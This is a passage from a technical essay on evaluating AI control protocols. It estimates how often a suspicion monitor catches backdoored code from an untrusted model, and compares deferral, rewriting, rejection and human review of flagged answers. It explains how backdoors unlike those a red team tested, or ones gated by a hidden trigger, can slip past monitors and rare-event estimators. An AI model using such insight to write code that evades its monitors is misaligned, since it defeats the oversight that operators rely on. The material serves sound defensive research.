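average generalised risk = (1 − *A*) × *p* × (1 − *p*) + *p*² / 2

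An area of 0.90 and a *p* of 1% give an average generalised risk of 0.10%, compared with 0.5% for a useless suspicion score. But this average covers the whole curve, including thresholds that nobody would use. Averaged only over false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%, the generalised risk in the example is about 0.47% (computed). Traub and colleagues also suggest a partial average when some of the range is irrelevant, and evaluations of deferral systems should nearly always use one.

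### How many backdoored answers are enough

Suppose a red team writes 100 backdoored answers and the monitor catches 57. The 95% interval for the true catch rate is roughly 47% to 66% (computed, like the other intervals here). If we still assume that 1% of answers are backdoored, generalised risk could be anywhere from 0.34% to 0.53%.

The relative uncertainty is larger for the chance of catching every backdoor in a series. For three independent backdoors, that chance could be anywhere from 10% to 29%. For ten, it could be from 0.05% to 1.6%, a thirtyfold range.

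If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* answers is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives about 3/*n*, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no misses. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

Even with no misses in 100 backdoored answers, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. The same limit applies if the experimenter sets the threshold just below the lowest of the 100 scores, which guarantees a perfect result on those answers. With a 3% miss rate, the chance of catching all of twenty independent backdoors is 54%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 backdoored answers with no misses.

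These intervals are accurate only if the 100 answers are independent. They may not be, because a red team often applies one idea to many tasks. Suppose it has 10 ideas and writes 10 backdoors from each, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers that share an idea. The 100 answers then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval around 57% widens to about 38% to 76%. Writing 50 backdoors, each from a different idea, would give a narrower interval than writing 100 from 10 ideas.

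The alternative to a red team is to wait for backdoors to turn up in ordinary work, which is far less efficient. In the example, 1,000 ordinary answers would contain about four accepted backdoors, so an estimate based on them would be very imprecise. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, put the standard error at about 48% of the estimate when they expect roughly four events.

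A red-team batch of 100 measures the 43% miss rate with a standard error of about 12% of its value. Getting the same precision from ordinary work would take about 17,500 answers (computed), and somebody would have to find every accepted backdoor among them. The red-team batch takes much less effort because it doesn't measure *p*, the fraction of ordinary answers that are backdoored, which has to be assumed.

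### When two neighbouring points can't be told apart

Two thresholds on one curve are measured on the same backdoored answers. Lowering the threshold can only increase the number the monitor catches, so the lower threshold is never less safe. Only the size of the safety gain is uncertain, and it depends entirely on the backdoored answers that score between the two thresholds.

Suppose the monitor catches 57 of 100 backdoored answers at a 5% false-alarm rate and 60 at a 6% rate. The separate intervals for the two catch rates overlap almost completely, but the gain should be measured by the share of backdoored answers that score between the two thresholds. That share is 3 out of 100, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Whether the extra false alarms are worthwhile could easily depend on where in that range the true gain lies. With 30 answers out of 1,000 between the thresholds, the interval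 narrows to about 2.0% to 4.3%.

Two thresholds have the same measured safety if no backdoored answer scores between them. With 100 backdoored answers, their true catch rates could still differ by up to about 3 percentage points, by the rule of three. Flat stretches on a published curve often appear only because the batch was small.

Comparing points from two different monitors requires a different calculation, because each monitor may catch backdoors that the other misses. Suppose that, of the same 100 backdoored answers, monitor A catches 57 and monitor B catches 65. If A alone catches 12 and B alone catches 20, the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about −3 to +19 percentage points, so B may not be better. If A alone catches 1 and B alone catches 9, the advantage is still 8 percentage points, but the interval runs from about 2 to 14.

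Small differences between two monitors' catch rates are very hard to detect when each monitor is tested on a separate batch of answers. Each batch would need about 4,200 backdoored answers to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 57% from one of 60%. Testing both monitors on the same answers usually requires far fewer.

### Reaching rarer events with fewer samples

Two unknowns in these calculations may be too small to measure by direct counting: how often the untrusted model writes backdoors and how often a very good monitor misses them. Researchers have developed several methods for estimating rare behaviour in language models, mostly for harmful or unwanted outputs from models that aren't hiding anything.

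Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that ordinary sampling fails when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/*n*, because a sample of *n* outputs will almost always contain no examples, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They tried *importance sampling*, which samples from a distribution altered to make the behaviour more common, then gives each example a lower weight to correct for the change. On models with one to four layers, it beat both ordinary sampling and methods that extrapolate from the models' internal activity.

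Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour being measured, and if they are hard to find, the estimate will probably be zero. This weakness matters for deliberate faults because a model that sabotages only tasks mentioning a particular company could easily produce that result.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's outputs for a fixed query. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the model's activity as it writes, which makes harmful outputs more common. They weight each output according to how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered model.

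This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain 0.05 examples on average. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so they were imprecise for rare outputs. For example, 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% (computed).

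A developer with access to a model's weights could in principle use the method to estimate how often the model backdoors a particular task. The altered model would have to write the same kinds of backdoor as the original, because the estimate is likely to be too low if the altered model favours different ones. A judge also has to recognise every backdoor. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade detection, which is the concern with an untrusted model.

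The result might not hold even for a reworded version of the same task. For one harmful query, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million. The worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised it to 19%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They transform these probabilities so that the extreme values should fall roughly on a straight line. They then fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

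They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability for any single query in a set of 90,000. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but cautioned that it might behave differently on open-ended tasks.

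The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, that nobody adapts the queries to the model, and that rare cases are more extreme versions of common ones. The last assumption could fail for a model that writes backdoors only after a specific trigger. Its probability of writing a backdoor could be near zero on every test query and near one when the trigger appears, in which case the ten highest test values would give no sign of the risk.

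*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives rare, severe responses. The method needs only the model's prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models, but it requires a graded measure of severity, such as the length of a response. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and generates variations on those prompts that are at least as severe. It repeats this until enough responses pass the target severity, then multiplies the shares from each step to get the estimate.

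Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort had an estimated 0.034% probability of producing a response that reached 20,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes). The estimate took 3,700 evaluations. At that probability, the same number of ordinary samples would produce about one such response. Across all the models, the method used between 200 and 3,700 evaluations.

The probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts that a second model helps to define, and Eshra and colleagues don't present them as rates for real use. Changing the second model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

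This stepwise method works poorly for estimating how often a model writes backdoors, because an answer either contains one or doesn't, and there may be no intermediate steps between the two. It works better for estimating the monitor's miss rate, because suspicion scores already vary by degree. An experimenter could start with a batch of red-team backdoors, keep the 10% with the lowest suspicion scores, have the red team vary them, and repeat until some of the backdoors score below the threshold.

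That experiment would estimate how often one way of writing backdoors gets past the monitor. It would need to vary the code using a random procedure that preserves the original probabilities, which people choosing variations by hand wouldn't do. It would also need a finely graded score, because tied values can bias the estimate at each step.

Parulekar and Liu apply a similar stepwise method to a model's internal activity and target even smaller probabilities, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They tested it only on the same kind of one- to four-layer models, and the event was a single predicted token. Their method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method from Wu and Hilton did better because it tended to overestimate.

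For backdoors, underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates, so an estimator that tends to overestimate may be preferable to a more accurate one. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behaviour.

None of these papers tests a model that hides faults in code on purpose. Their methods offer little advantage at miss rates like the 17% to 43% in the example, because a few hundred red-team backdoors are enough for a usable estimate. They would be more useful for a monitor that misses fewer than about one backdoor in 1,000, because counting misses directly would take thousands of answers.

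## Comparing deferral with flagging and rewriting

Deferral is one of four things a system can do with an answer that scores above the threshold. It can also reject the answer and return nothing, send it to a human reviewer, or have the trusted model rewrite it, editing the untrusted model's code to remove anything suspicious instead of starting from scratch. The monitor selects the same answers in every case, so any difference between the options comes from what happens afterwards.

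### Four sets of formulas

In the table, *A* is the untrusted model's accuracy, *B* is the trusted model's accuracy, *d* is the false-alarm rate and *c* is the catch rate. The table assumes that flagged tasks are of average difficulty.

Rewriting adds two unknowns: the share *W* of flagged clean answers that are correct after rewriting, and the share *s* of flagged backdoors that survive it. Human review adds three: the share *h* of flagged backdoors that the reviewer recognises, the share *e* of correct, clean answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and the minutes *m* that each review takes.

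| Response | Usefulness | Safety for one backdoored answer | Reviewer's time for *N* answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | (1 − *d*) × *A* | *c* | none |
| Human review | (1 − *d* × *e*) × *A* | *c* × *h* | about *d* × *N* × *m* |
| Deferral | (1 − *d*) × *A* + *d* × *B* | *c* | none |
| Rewriting | (1 − *d*) × *A* + *d* × *W* | *c* × (1 − *s*) | none |

The formula for review time assumes that backdoors are rare, so nearly all flagged answers are false alarms. Rejecting an answer takes no review time, but someone may still have to write the missing code.

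At a given threshold, no response to flagged code can be safer than rejection or deferral. Human review and rewriting offer more usefulness, but both give a flagged backdoor another chance to get through.

### The 2023 APPS pair as an example

Suppose GPT-4 is the untrusted model and GPT-3.5 the trusted one, with their 2023 APPS scores of 36.1% and 21.0%. The other inputs are assumed, and the results below are computed. The monitor flags 5% of clean answers and 57% of backdoored ones, as in the earlier ROC example. Rewritten answers are correct 33% of the time, and 10% of backdoors survive rewriting. The fallible reviewer recognises 60% of flagged backdoors and wrongly rejects 40% of correct answers. Each review takes 3.5 minutes.

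| Response | Tasks solved | Usefulness relative to GPT-4 alone | Safety | Review time per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 34.3% | 95.0% | 57% | none |
| Review by a perfect reviewer | 36.1% | 100% | 57% | 2.9 hours |
| Review by a fallible reviewer | 35.4% | 98.0% | 34% | 2.9 hours |
| Deferral | 35.3% | 97.9% | 57% | none |
| Rewriting | 35.9% | 99.6% | 51% | none |

Deferral is at least as safe and useful as rejection, so rejection makes sense only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. With three hours of work, the fallible reviewer achieves the same usefulness as deferral but stops far fewer backdoors.

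The choice between deferral and rewriting is less obvious. Rewriting solves 6 more tasks per 1,000 than deferral but lets through about 6 more of every 100 backdoored answers.

### The assumptions that decide the ranking

Rewriting is more useful than deferral if *W* is greater than *B*, that is, if the trusted model does better when it edits the untrusted model's code than when it writes code from scratch. For this pair, ignoring any wrong answers that rewriting fixes, the trusted model has to keep at least 58% of the correct answers correct. The 33% in the example is based on the assumption that it keeps about 91% of them correct.

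Comparing deferral and rewriting at the same threshold slightly understates the benefit of rewriting, which loses so little usefulness per false alarm that it can use a lower threshold. If one backdoor in ten survives rewriting, flagging 7% of clean answers instead of 5% brings safety back up to 57%. Usefulness is then 99.4%, still well above deferral's 97.9%.

That advantage would disappear if enough backdoors survived. The last column below gives the survival rate at which rewriting, with its threshold lowered to reach 57% safety, is exactly as useful as deferral.

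| Rewritten answers that are correct (assumed) | Usefulness of rewriting with 5% flagged (computed) | Break-even survival rate (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 97.9% | 0% |
| 25% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 99.2% | 24% |
| 33% | 99.6% | 35% |

So the ranking depends on *W* and *s* together, and an experimenter who measures only one of them can't say which response is better.

Human review is more useful than deferral if the reviewer wrongly rejects less than 42% of correct answers, a threshold equal to (*A* − *B*) / *A* for this pair. Passing the rejected tasks on to the trusted model would raise the fallible reviewer's usefulness from 98.0% to 99.2%, but it would not improve safety, which depends on *h*.

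### How often reviewers notice security faults

Reviewers who aren't thinking about security miss most security faults. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, mostly software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of Java with two vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instructions, 1 noticed the logged passwords and 7 noticed MD5. Of 41 others who were told to look for security problems, 19 (46%) noticed the logged passwords and 25 (61%) noticed MD5. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference.

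A flag from a monitor is more specific than an instruction to think about security, because it singles out one piece of code. An earlier experiment came close to testing the effect of such a flag. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 reviewers code for managing employees' holidays. The version given to 80 of them contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a textbook fault that lets an attacker slip database commands into an input. The version given to the other 66 failed to reject negative numbers, a fault that a user could exploit.

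On a first reading, 65% of participants found the SQL injection and 21% found the missing check. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again, which raised the totals to 81% and 32%.

A backdoor in a short exercise probably resembles the missing check more than the SQL injection, because it has no recognisable attack pattern. Setting *h* to 32% in the example gives a safety of 18%, and setting it to 81% gives 46% (both computed).

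Every warning in that experiment was true, whereas nearly all of a monitor's flags may be false. If one answer in a thousand contains a backdoor, only about one in 89 flagged answers does (computed). A reviewer who has just cleared fifty answers that had no backdoor may not read the next one very carefully.

In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge warnings from a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, each with an explanation written by a language model. Five of the ten warnings were false. Participants judged 46% of the warnings correctly with one version of the explanations and 53% with the other, or 56% and 63% if "unsure" doesn't count as an error. Calling every warning real would have scored about 50%.

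The fallible reviewer in the example roughly matches those scores, assuming errors are equally common on real and false warnings. The participants weren't specialists, though. Fourteen had never used such a scanner, and half had less than a year's experience with Java.

Specialised experience doesn't guarantee much better results. *Defying the Odds* (2024) tested 35 developers of smart contracts, which are programs that handle assets on a blockchain. Each developer reviewed three vulnerable files. Seven found at least one vulnerability, and 29 would have released at least one of the files. Developers who had been reviewing such code for longer didn't tend to find more vulnerabilities.

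None of these experiments used backdoors that a monitor had already caught. Such backdoors are likely to be easier to spot, so *h* could be higher for them than these figures suggest. It would have to be measured, and I know of no reason to expect it to be close to 100%.

Showing the reviewer where to look may also help. The Lily detector from Kokkonis and colleagues reduced the code that a person had to check to under a dozen lines, even in releases that changed thousands or millions. The gain would be smaller on a twenty-line exercise. Pointing to a place also has a drawback. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 professional developers in which those who started from a model's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found a greater number of minor problems than developers working without the review, but not of serious ones.

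### What a review budget buys

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a reviewer would read about 50 of every 1,000 answers. The 3.5 minutes in the example is the median time participants spent on each warning in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues. The median fell with practice, from 5.1 minutes on the first warning in a session to 1.2 on the fourth. The smart-contract developers took a median of 17.6 minutes per file. At that pace, the 50 answers would take nearly 15 hours instead of 3.

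Reviewers can spend more time on code without reading it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes labelled as written by a language model. The label made them look at the code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer inspection. The study didn't measure how many faults they found.

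A fallible reviewer could in principle make up for missed backdoors by reading more answers. To match deferral, which stops 57% of backdoored answers, the reviewer in the example would need a threshold that flags 41% of clean answers. Reading would then take 24 hours per 1,000 answers, and usefulness would fall to about 84% (all computed).

Suppose instead that the budget is one hour, which is enough to review 17 of the 50 flagged answers. The result then depends mostly on what the system does with the other 33. Safety is about 12% if it accepts them unread and about 49% if it defers them (both computed, with the 17 chosen at random). An experiment that reports a result for "human review" therefore omits the most important detail if it doesn't say what happens to the answers reviewers have no time to read.

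Real projects vary widely in how much they review model-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted an average of 3.6 human reviews per pull request (a proposed code change) from GitHub's Copilot agent. It had review records for about half of Copilot's pull requests and only 5% of those from OpenAI's Codex. An experiment with one reviewer per flagged answer therefore doesn't represent any typical practice.

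### How well models repair code

The best evidence on rewriting comes from attempts to repair ordinary vulnerabilities. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini Flash model (the paper gives its version as both 2.0 and 3.0) write 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java projects. The prompt included the type of vulnerability and an instruction to keep everything else working. Each patch had to compile, withstand a test that exploits the vulnerability, and pass the project's own tests.

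| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and working | 79 | 24.8% |
| Working but still exploitable | 33 | 10.3% |
| Secure but no longer working | 1 | 0.3% |
| Still exploitable and no longer working | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

Whether this supports the assumption that one backdoor in ten survives depends on what counts as surviving. If the rewritten code must both work and contain the fault, the share is 10.3%, almost exactly the assumed figure. If it only has to contain the fault, the share is 62%, and safety in the example falls from 51% to 22% (computed). Lowering the threshold could not bring safety back to 51%, because even rewriting every answer would stop only 38% of backdoors.

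The stricter count is safer unless the operator has tests that would reveal the broken code. Many of the 164 patches that failed on both counts may have broken very little. The median patch passed 99.9% of a project's tests, so a user could easily mistake some of the failed patches for working code.

The results are also discouraging for *W*, since only 35% of the patches passed all the functional tests. If only 35% of GPT-4's correct answers stayed correct after rewriting, *W* would be about 13% and usefulness would be 96.8%, which is better than rejection but worse than deferral (computed).

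That is probably too pessimistic for short exercises, since these patches had to change code in large projects, and a trusted model that finds nothing wrong with a clean answer can leave it alone. But the exercises are harder in another way, because a trusted model usually knows only that something about the answer is suspicious, while the Gemini model knew which type of fault to look for. Success also varied with the type of fault, from 45% for infinite loops to none of the 40 patches for missing input checks, which are closer to the sort of backdoor that fits in an exercise.

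A rewriting model can also fail by changing the code around a fault without fixing it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's patch for code that ran a system command built from a user's input. The patch added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and it passed the available tests.

Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in seven coding agents on a mix of repair and code-writing tasks. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases where the code passed the functional checks but was vulnerable. In about 31% of those cases, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability. Such accidental faults don't count as backdoors, but they still leave the user with insecure code, and deferring to a weaker model can introduce them too.

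The trusted model has to notice a fault before it can deliberately remove it. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models for a security review of 89 pieces of their own code that a formal proof had shown to be vulnerable. They recognised the problem in 70 and missed it in the other 19 (21%). A survival rate of one in ten therefore seems optimistic, although a thorough rewrite might remove a fault that the model never noticed.

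Such figures go out of date quickly. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o in October 2024 was much worse at judging its own code than the three models tested in September 2025 were at judging theirs. There is no reason to expect human reviewers to have improved at that rate, so the case for rewriting over human review will probably get stronger as trusted models improve.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

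All four responses should start from the same answers, with the same suspicion scores. As with deferral, the trusted model needs to rewrite each answer only once to give results for every threshold. Having humans review every answer is too expensive, so human review will usually give one or two points instead of a curve. Those points should be compared with the other responses at the same threshold, and also at the same safety or the same usefulness.

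The scoring also has to be the same, which is hardest for rewriting. Running the red team's original trigger isn't enough to check whether the backdoor is still there, because a rewritten appointment function might give the right number for the red team's list but the wrong one for another list with the same start time. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the general point that a patch can pass every such replay while the fault stays reachable by another route. Real projects have shipped such incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites one in PyYAML, a widely used Python library, that later let attackers run their own code.

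*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts a repair as successful only if the code builds, blocks several variants of the attack and passes all the functional tests. This is a good rule to copy for rewritten answers. An expert should then read a sample of the answers that pass.

The review budget should be a fixed number of minutes, including time spent on false alarms, with a stated rule for handling answers that the reviewers don't get to. If the human reviewers can run tests or consult a model, the trusted model should have the same help when it rewrites code.

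Comparing the four responses requires measuring their usefulness on the same scale and the same tasks. In the example, rejection keeps 95% of GPT-4's usefulness but recovers only 88% of the performance gap. Dropping the tasks that GPT-4 gets wrong would leave rejection at 95% but could lower deferral from 97.9% to about 96%. The 96% figure is computed by assuming that the two models' successes are independent within each difficulty level.

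A small sample can also leave it unclear whether the survival rate is above or below break-even. If the monitor flags 57 backdoored answers and the backdoor survives rewriting in 6 of them, the 95% interval for the survival rate is about 4% to 22% (computed). That range includes the break-even rate in the earlier table for the case where 25% of rewritten answers are correct.

Repeated runs on the same tasks add less information than new tasks. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of running a model as a code reviewer on eight cases with planted defects, with 24 results for each method. One method found the defect 22 times and another 14 times. The difference looked significant before correcting for the repeated cases (*p* = 0.017), but not after (*p* = 0.0625). The better method also made two passes over the code and the other only one, so they didn't use equal amounts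 of compute.

### Choosing a response

Deferral is the best default for self-contained exercises when the trusted model is a reasonable programmer. It takes no reviewer time, and estimating its safety takes fewer measurements than for rewriting or human review. It is also the better choice when safety has to be very high. If one backdoor in ten survives rewriting, then rewriting every answer gives at most 90% safety, with 91% of GPT-4's usefulness. Deferral keeps 88% of GPT-4's usefulness at 90% safety and can also reach higher safety levels. These safety and usefulness figures are all computed.

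Rewriting is worth its extra risk when the trusted model is much better at editing code than at writing it from scratch. This is most likely when the trusted model is much weaker than the untrusted one, or when an answer is long and only a small part of it looks suspicious. Before relying on rewriting, the operator should have tested that few backdoors of the kinds that matter survive it.

Rejection suits tasks where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. It also avoids running the trusted model on tasks it would almost always fail.

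Human review is best kept for a small number of flagged answers where a mistake would be serious, with reviewers who know what to look for and have enough time. The operator can also use it to find out whether the untrusted model is writing backdoors, which the other responses don't reveal. Review doesn't have to delay anyone's work, because the system can defer a suspicious answer immediately and keep the original for someone to read later.

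## What a measured curve says about behaviour that was not tested

All four responses to a flagged answer depend on the catch rate, which the experimenter measures on backdoors written by a red team. A misbehaving model might write other kinds of backdoors, and these could receive different suspicion scores. If they did, the measured catch rate would no longer apply at the same threshold.

### Same threshold, different scores

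In the earlier ROC example, clean answers score 0 on average and backdoored answers score 1.81. Suppose the scores for other kinds of fault have the same spread but different averages. The table shows the resulting catch rates at two thresholds.

| Average score of the faults (assumed) | Catch rate at 5% false alarms (computed) | Catch rate at 20% false alarms (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 91% | 98% |
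| 1.81, the kind tested | 57% | 83% |
| 1.0 | 26% | 56% |
| 0, the same as clean code | 5% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 2% | 9% |

Usefulness is the same in every row, so a point on the curve moves only along the safety axis. For faults that average 1.0, the operator would have to accept about 20% false alarms to get back to the original 57%, and would lose 6 solved tasks per 100 instead of 1.5. But the operator would have no reason to lower the threshold before seeing such faults.

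A pooled catch rate also depends on the mix of faults. If 90% of a red team's backdoors score 3.0 on average and the rest score 0 on average, the monitor catches 83% of them at the 5% threshold. If the proportions are reversed, it catches 14%. Testing more backdoors in the same proportions would reduce the sampling error, but the catch rate would still apply only to that mix.

The catch rate can't fall by more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For averages of 1.81 and 1.0, the distance is 0.32, so the catch rate must be at least 25%. The actual rate is 26%, just above that minimum. Calculating this limit requires the score distribution of the new faults, which nobody has before seeing them.

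*GradPCA* (2025) proves that this problem has no general solution. Any fixed detector of unfamiliar inputs does no better than random guessing on some distribution of inputs. The theorem allows any inputs, whereas a backdoor has to be working code with a hidden fault, so a particular monitor might still catch every real backdoor. Proving that it does would require an assumption about what backdoors look like.

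The false-alarm rate is easier to guarantee because it depends only on clean answers. For any outlier detector, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate that holds at every threshold simultaneously. The experimenter can therefore choose a threshold after seeing the whole curve, without the correction for multiple candidates described earlier.

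Some guarantees hold even when the faults are arbitrary. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives an upper bound on the share of flagged items that are clean, even if every outlier comes from a different distribution. Suppose a monitor flags 120 of 1,000 answers and the bound implies that at most 70 of those 120 are clean. Then at least 50 flagged answers must differ from ordinary clean work. But safety depends on the faults among the 880 unflagged answers, and the bound gives no information about them.

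### A guarantee for inputs chosen by an adversary

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a learner can have guarantees against arbitrary inputs if it may refuse to classify some of them. The learner sorts inputs into two classes, such as explicit and harmless images. It receives *n* labelled training examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and picks a classifier that labels them all correctly. An adversary who knows the classifier and the learning algorithm then takes *n* fresh test examples and replaces as many as it likes with inputs of its own. The learner sees the altered test set without labels before deciding which inputs to reject.

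The learner needs those unlabelled test examples because an adversary who finds a single mistake can fill the test set with copies of it. A rule fixed in advance that accepts one copy will accept them all, but a learner that sees the whole test set can notice many examples crowded into a region where it had no training examples.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees with it on accepted test examples that make up more than a fraction *ε* of the test set. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, then looks for another such classifier. Each round removes more than a fraction *ε* of the test set, so there can be at most 1/*ε* rounds.

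When the search stops, the first classifier can be wrong on at most *ε* of the test set. If it were wrong more often, the correct classifier would disagree with it that often, and the search would have found the correct classifier. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects other examples from the same distribution.

The theorem limits two error rates. One is the share of the test set that the learner accepts and gets wrong. The other is the share of the original test examples, before the adversary's changes, that the final rule would reject. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, neither exceeds:

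*ε* = √((2*d* / *n*) × log₂(2*n*)) + (1 / *n*) × log₂(1 / *δ*)

Here *d* is the *VC dimension* of the class of classifiers that the learner considers. It measures the class's complexity as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag everything above this score" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can flag the lower of two scores without flagging the higher. The theorem assumes that *d* is finite and that the class contains the correct classifier.

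For a VC dimension of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is about 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million (computed). The first error rate is a share of all test examples, like the generalised risk described earlier, so it can be low even if the catch rate is zero. For example, if 1% of a million answers contained backdoors and the system accepted every one, its error rate would still be within the 2% limit.

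The theorem doesn't limit how much of the altered test set the learner rejects. If an adversary fills the set with strange inputs, the learner should reject most of it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the two rates the theorem does limit can be traded against each other. If accepted errors may reach a share *ε*, the limit on rejections of ordinary inputs is roughly proportional to *d* / (*nε*), so halving one limit approximately doubles the other.

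### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must act on each input before seeing the rest of the test set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that predicts or abstains on each input and then sees the correct label. An adversary may inject any number of inputs among the clean ones. Mistakes always count as errors, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. The learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, but not which inputs are clean.

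The learner tracks every classifier that fits the labels so far. It measures the remaining ambiguity by the probability that these classifiers could still label a few fresh clean inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it works out how much ambiguity would remain under each label and abstains if a lot would remain under both. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more ambiguity. If that prediction is wrong, the correct label removes at least 40% of the ambiguity, which limits the number of mistakes.

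Over *T* inputs, this learner makes at most *d*² log *T* mistakes and abstains on at most 6*d* clean inputs on average, however many inputs the adversary injects. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved these limits to a multiple of *d* log *T* mistakes and an average of at most two clean abstentions. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 inputs, the improved formula allows about 320 mistakes (computed).

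The guarantees are much weaker if the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions must then grow at least as fast as √*T* for some classes, even ones with a VC dimension of 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first guarantee that covers every class with a finite VC dimension.

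Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and clean abstentions against an adversary who fixes its inputs in advance. If mistakes grow like *T*^*α*, for any *α* from 0 up to 1, clean abstentions grow like *dT*^(1−*α*). Against an adversary who reacts to the learner's decisions, their guarantee requires the class to have additional structure.

### The trade-off under any rejection rule

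The trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness doesn't depend on a particular algorithm. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) considers a fixed classifier that rejects every input in some region. The classifier's *nominal error* is the share of ordinary inputs that it misclassifies or rejects, and its *adversarial error* is the share of altered inputs that it misclassifies without rejecting. The paper proves that enlarging the region raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, whatever rule selected the region.

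The proof concerns only the added part of the region. Ordinary inputs there that the classifier previously classified correctly now count as errors, while altered inputs that used to fool it no longer do. The same reasoning applies to lowering a suspicion threshold, so the direction of the curve is guaranteed even for untested faults, but its height and steepness are not. In the table above, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% adds 30 percentage points to the catch rate for faults averaging 1.0, but only 7 for those averaging 3.0 or −0.5.

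The theorem compares a rejection region only with a larger region that contains it. A better monitor flags different answers, so it can improve both safety and usefulness.

### Which assumptions hold for code

The most serious failure is in the assumption about the function class. The guarantees from Goldwasser and colleagues and the sequential results require a class of limited complexity that contains a rule labelling every input correctly. For code, that rule would have to separate backdoored answers from clean ones without error, and nobody has a suitable class. Threshold rules on a suspicion score are simple enough, but no threshold separates the two groups perfectly if their scores overlap.

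Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse the case where the best rule in the class is wrong on a small share *η* of inputs. In general, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates below a multiple of √*η*. If *η* were 4%, √*η* would be 20%. The learner also needs an *η* that holds for the adversary's inputs, so this version still has the problem of untested faults.

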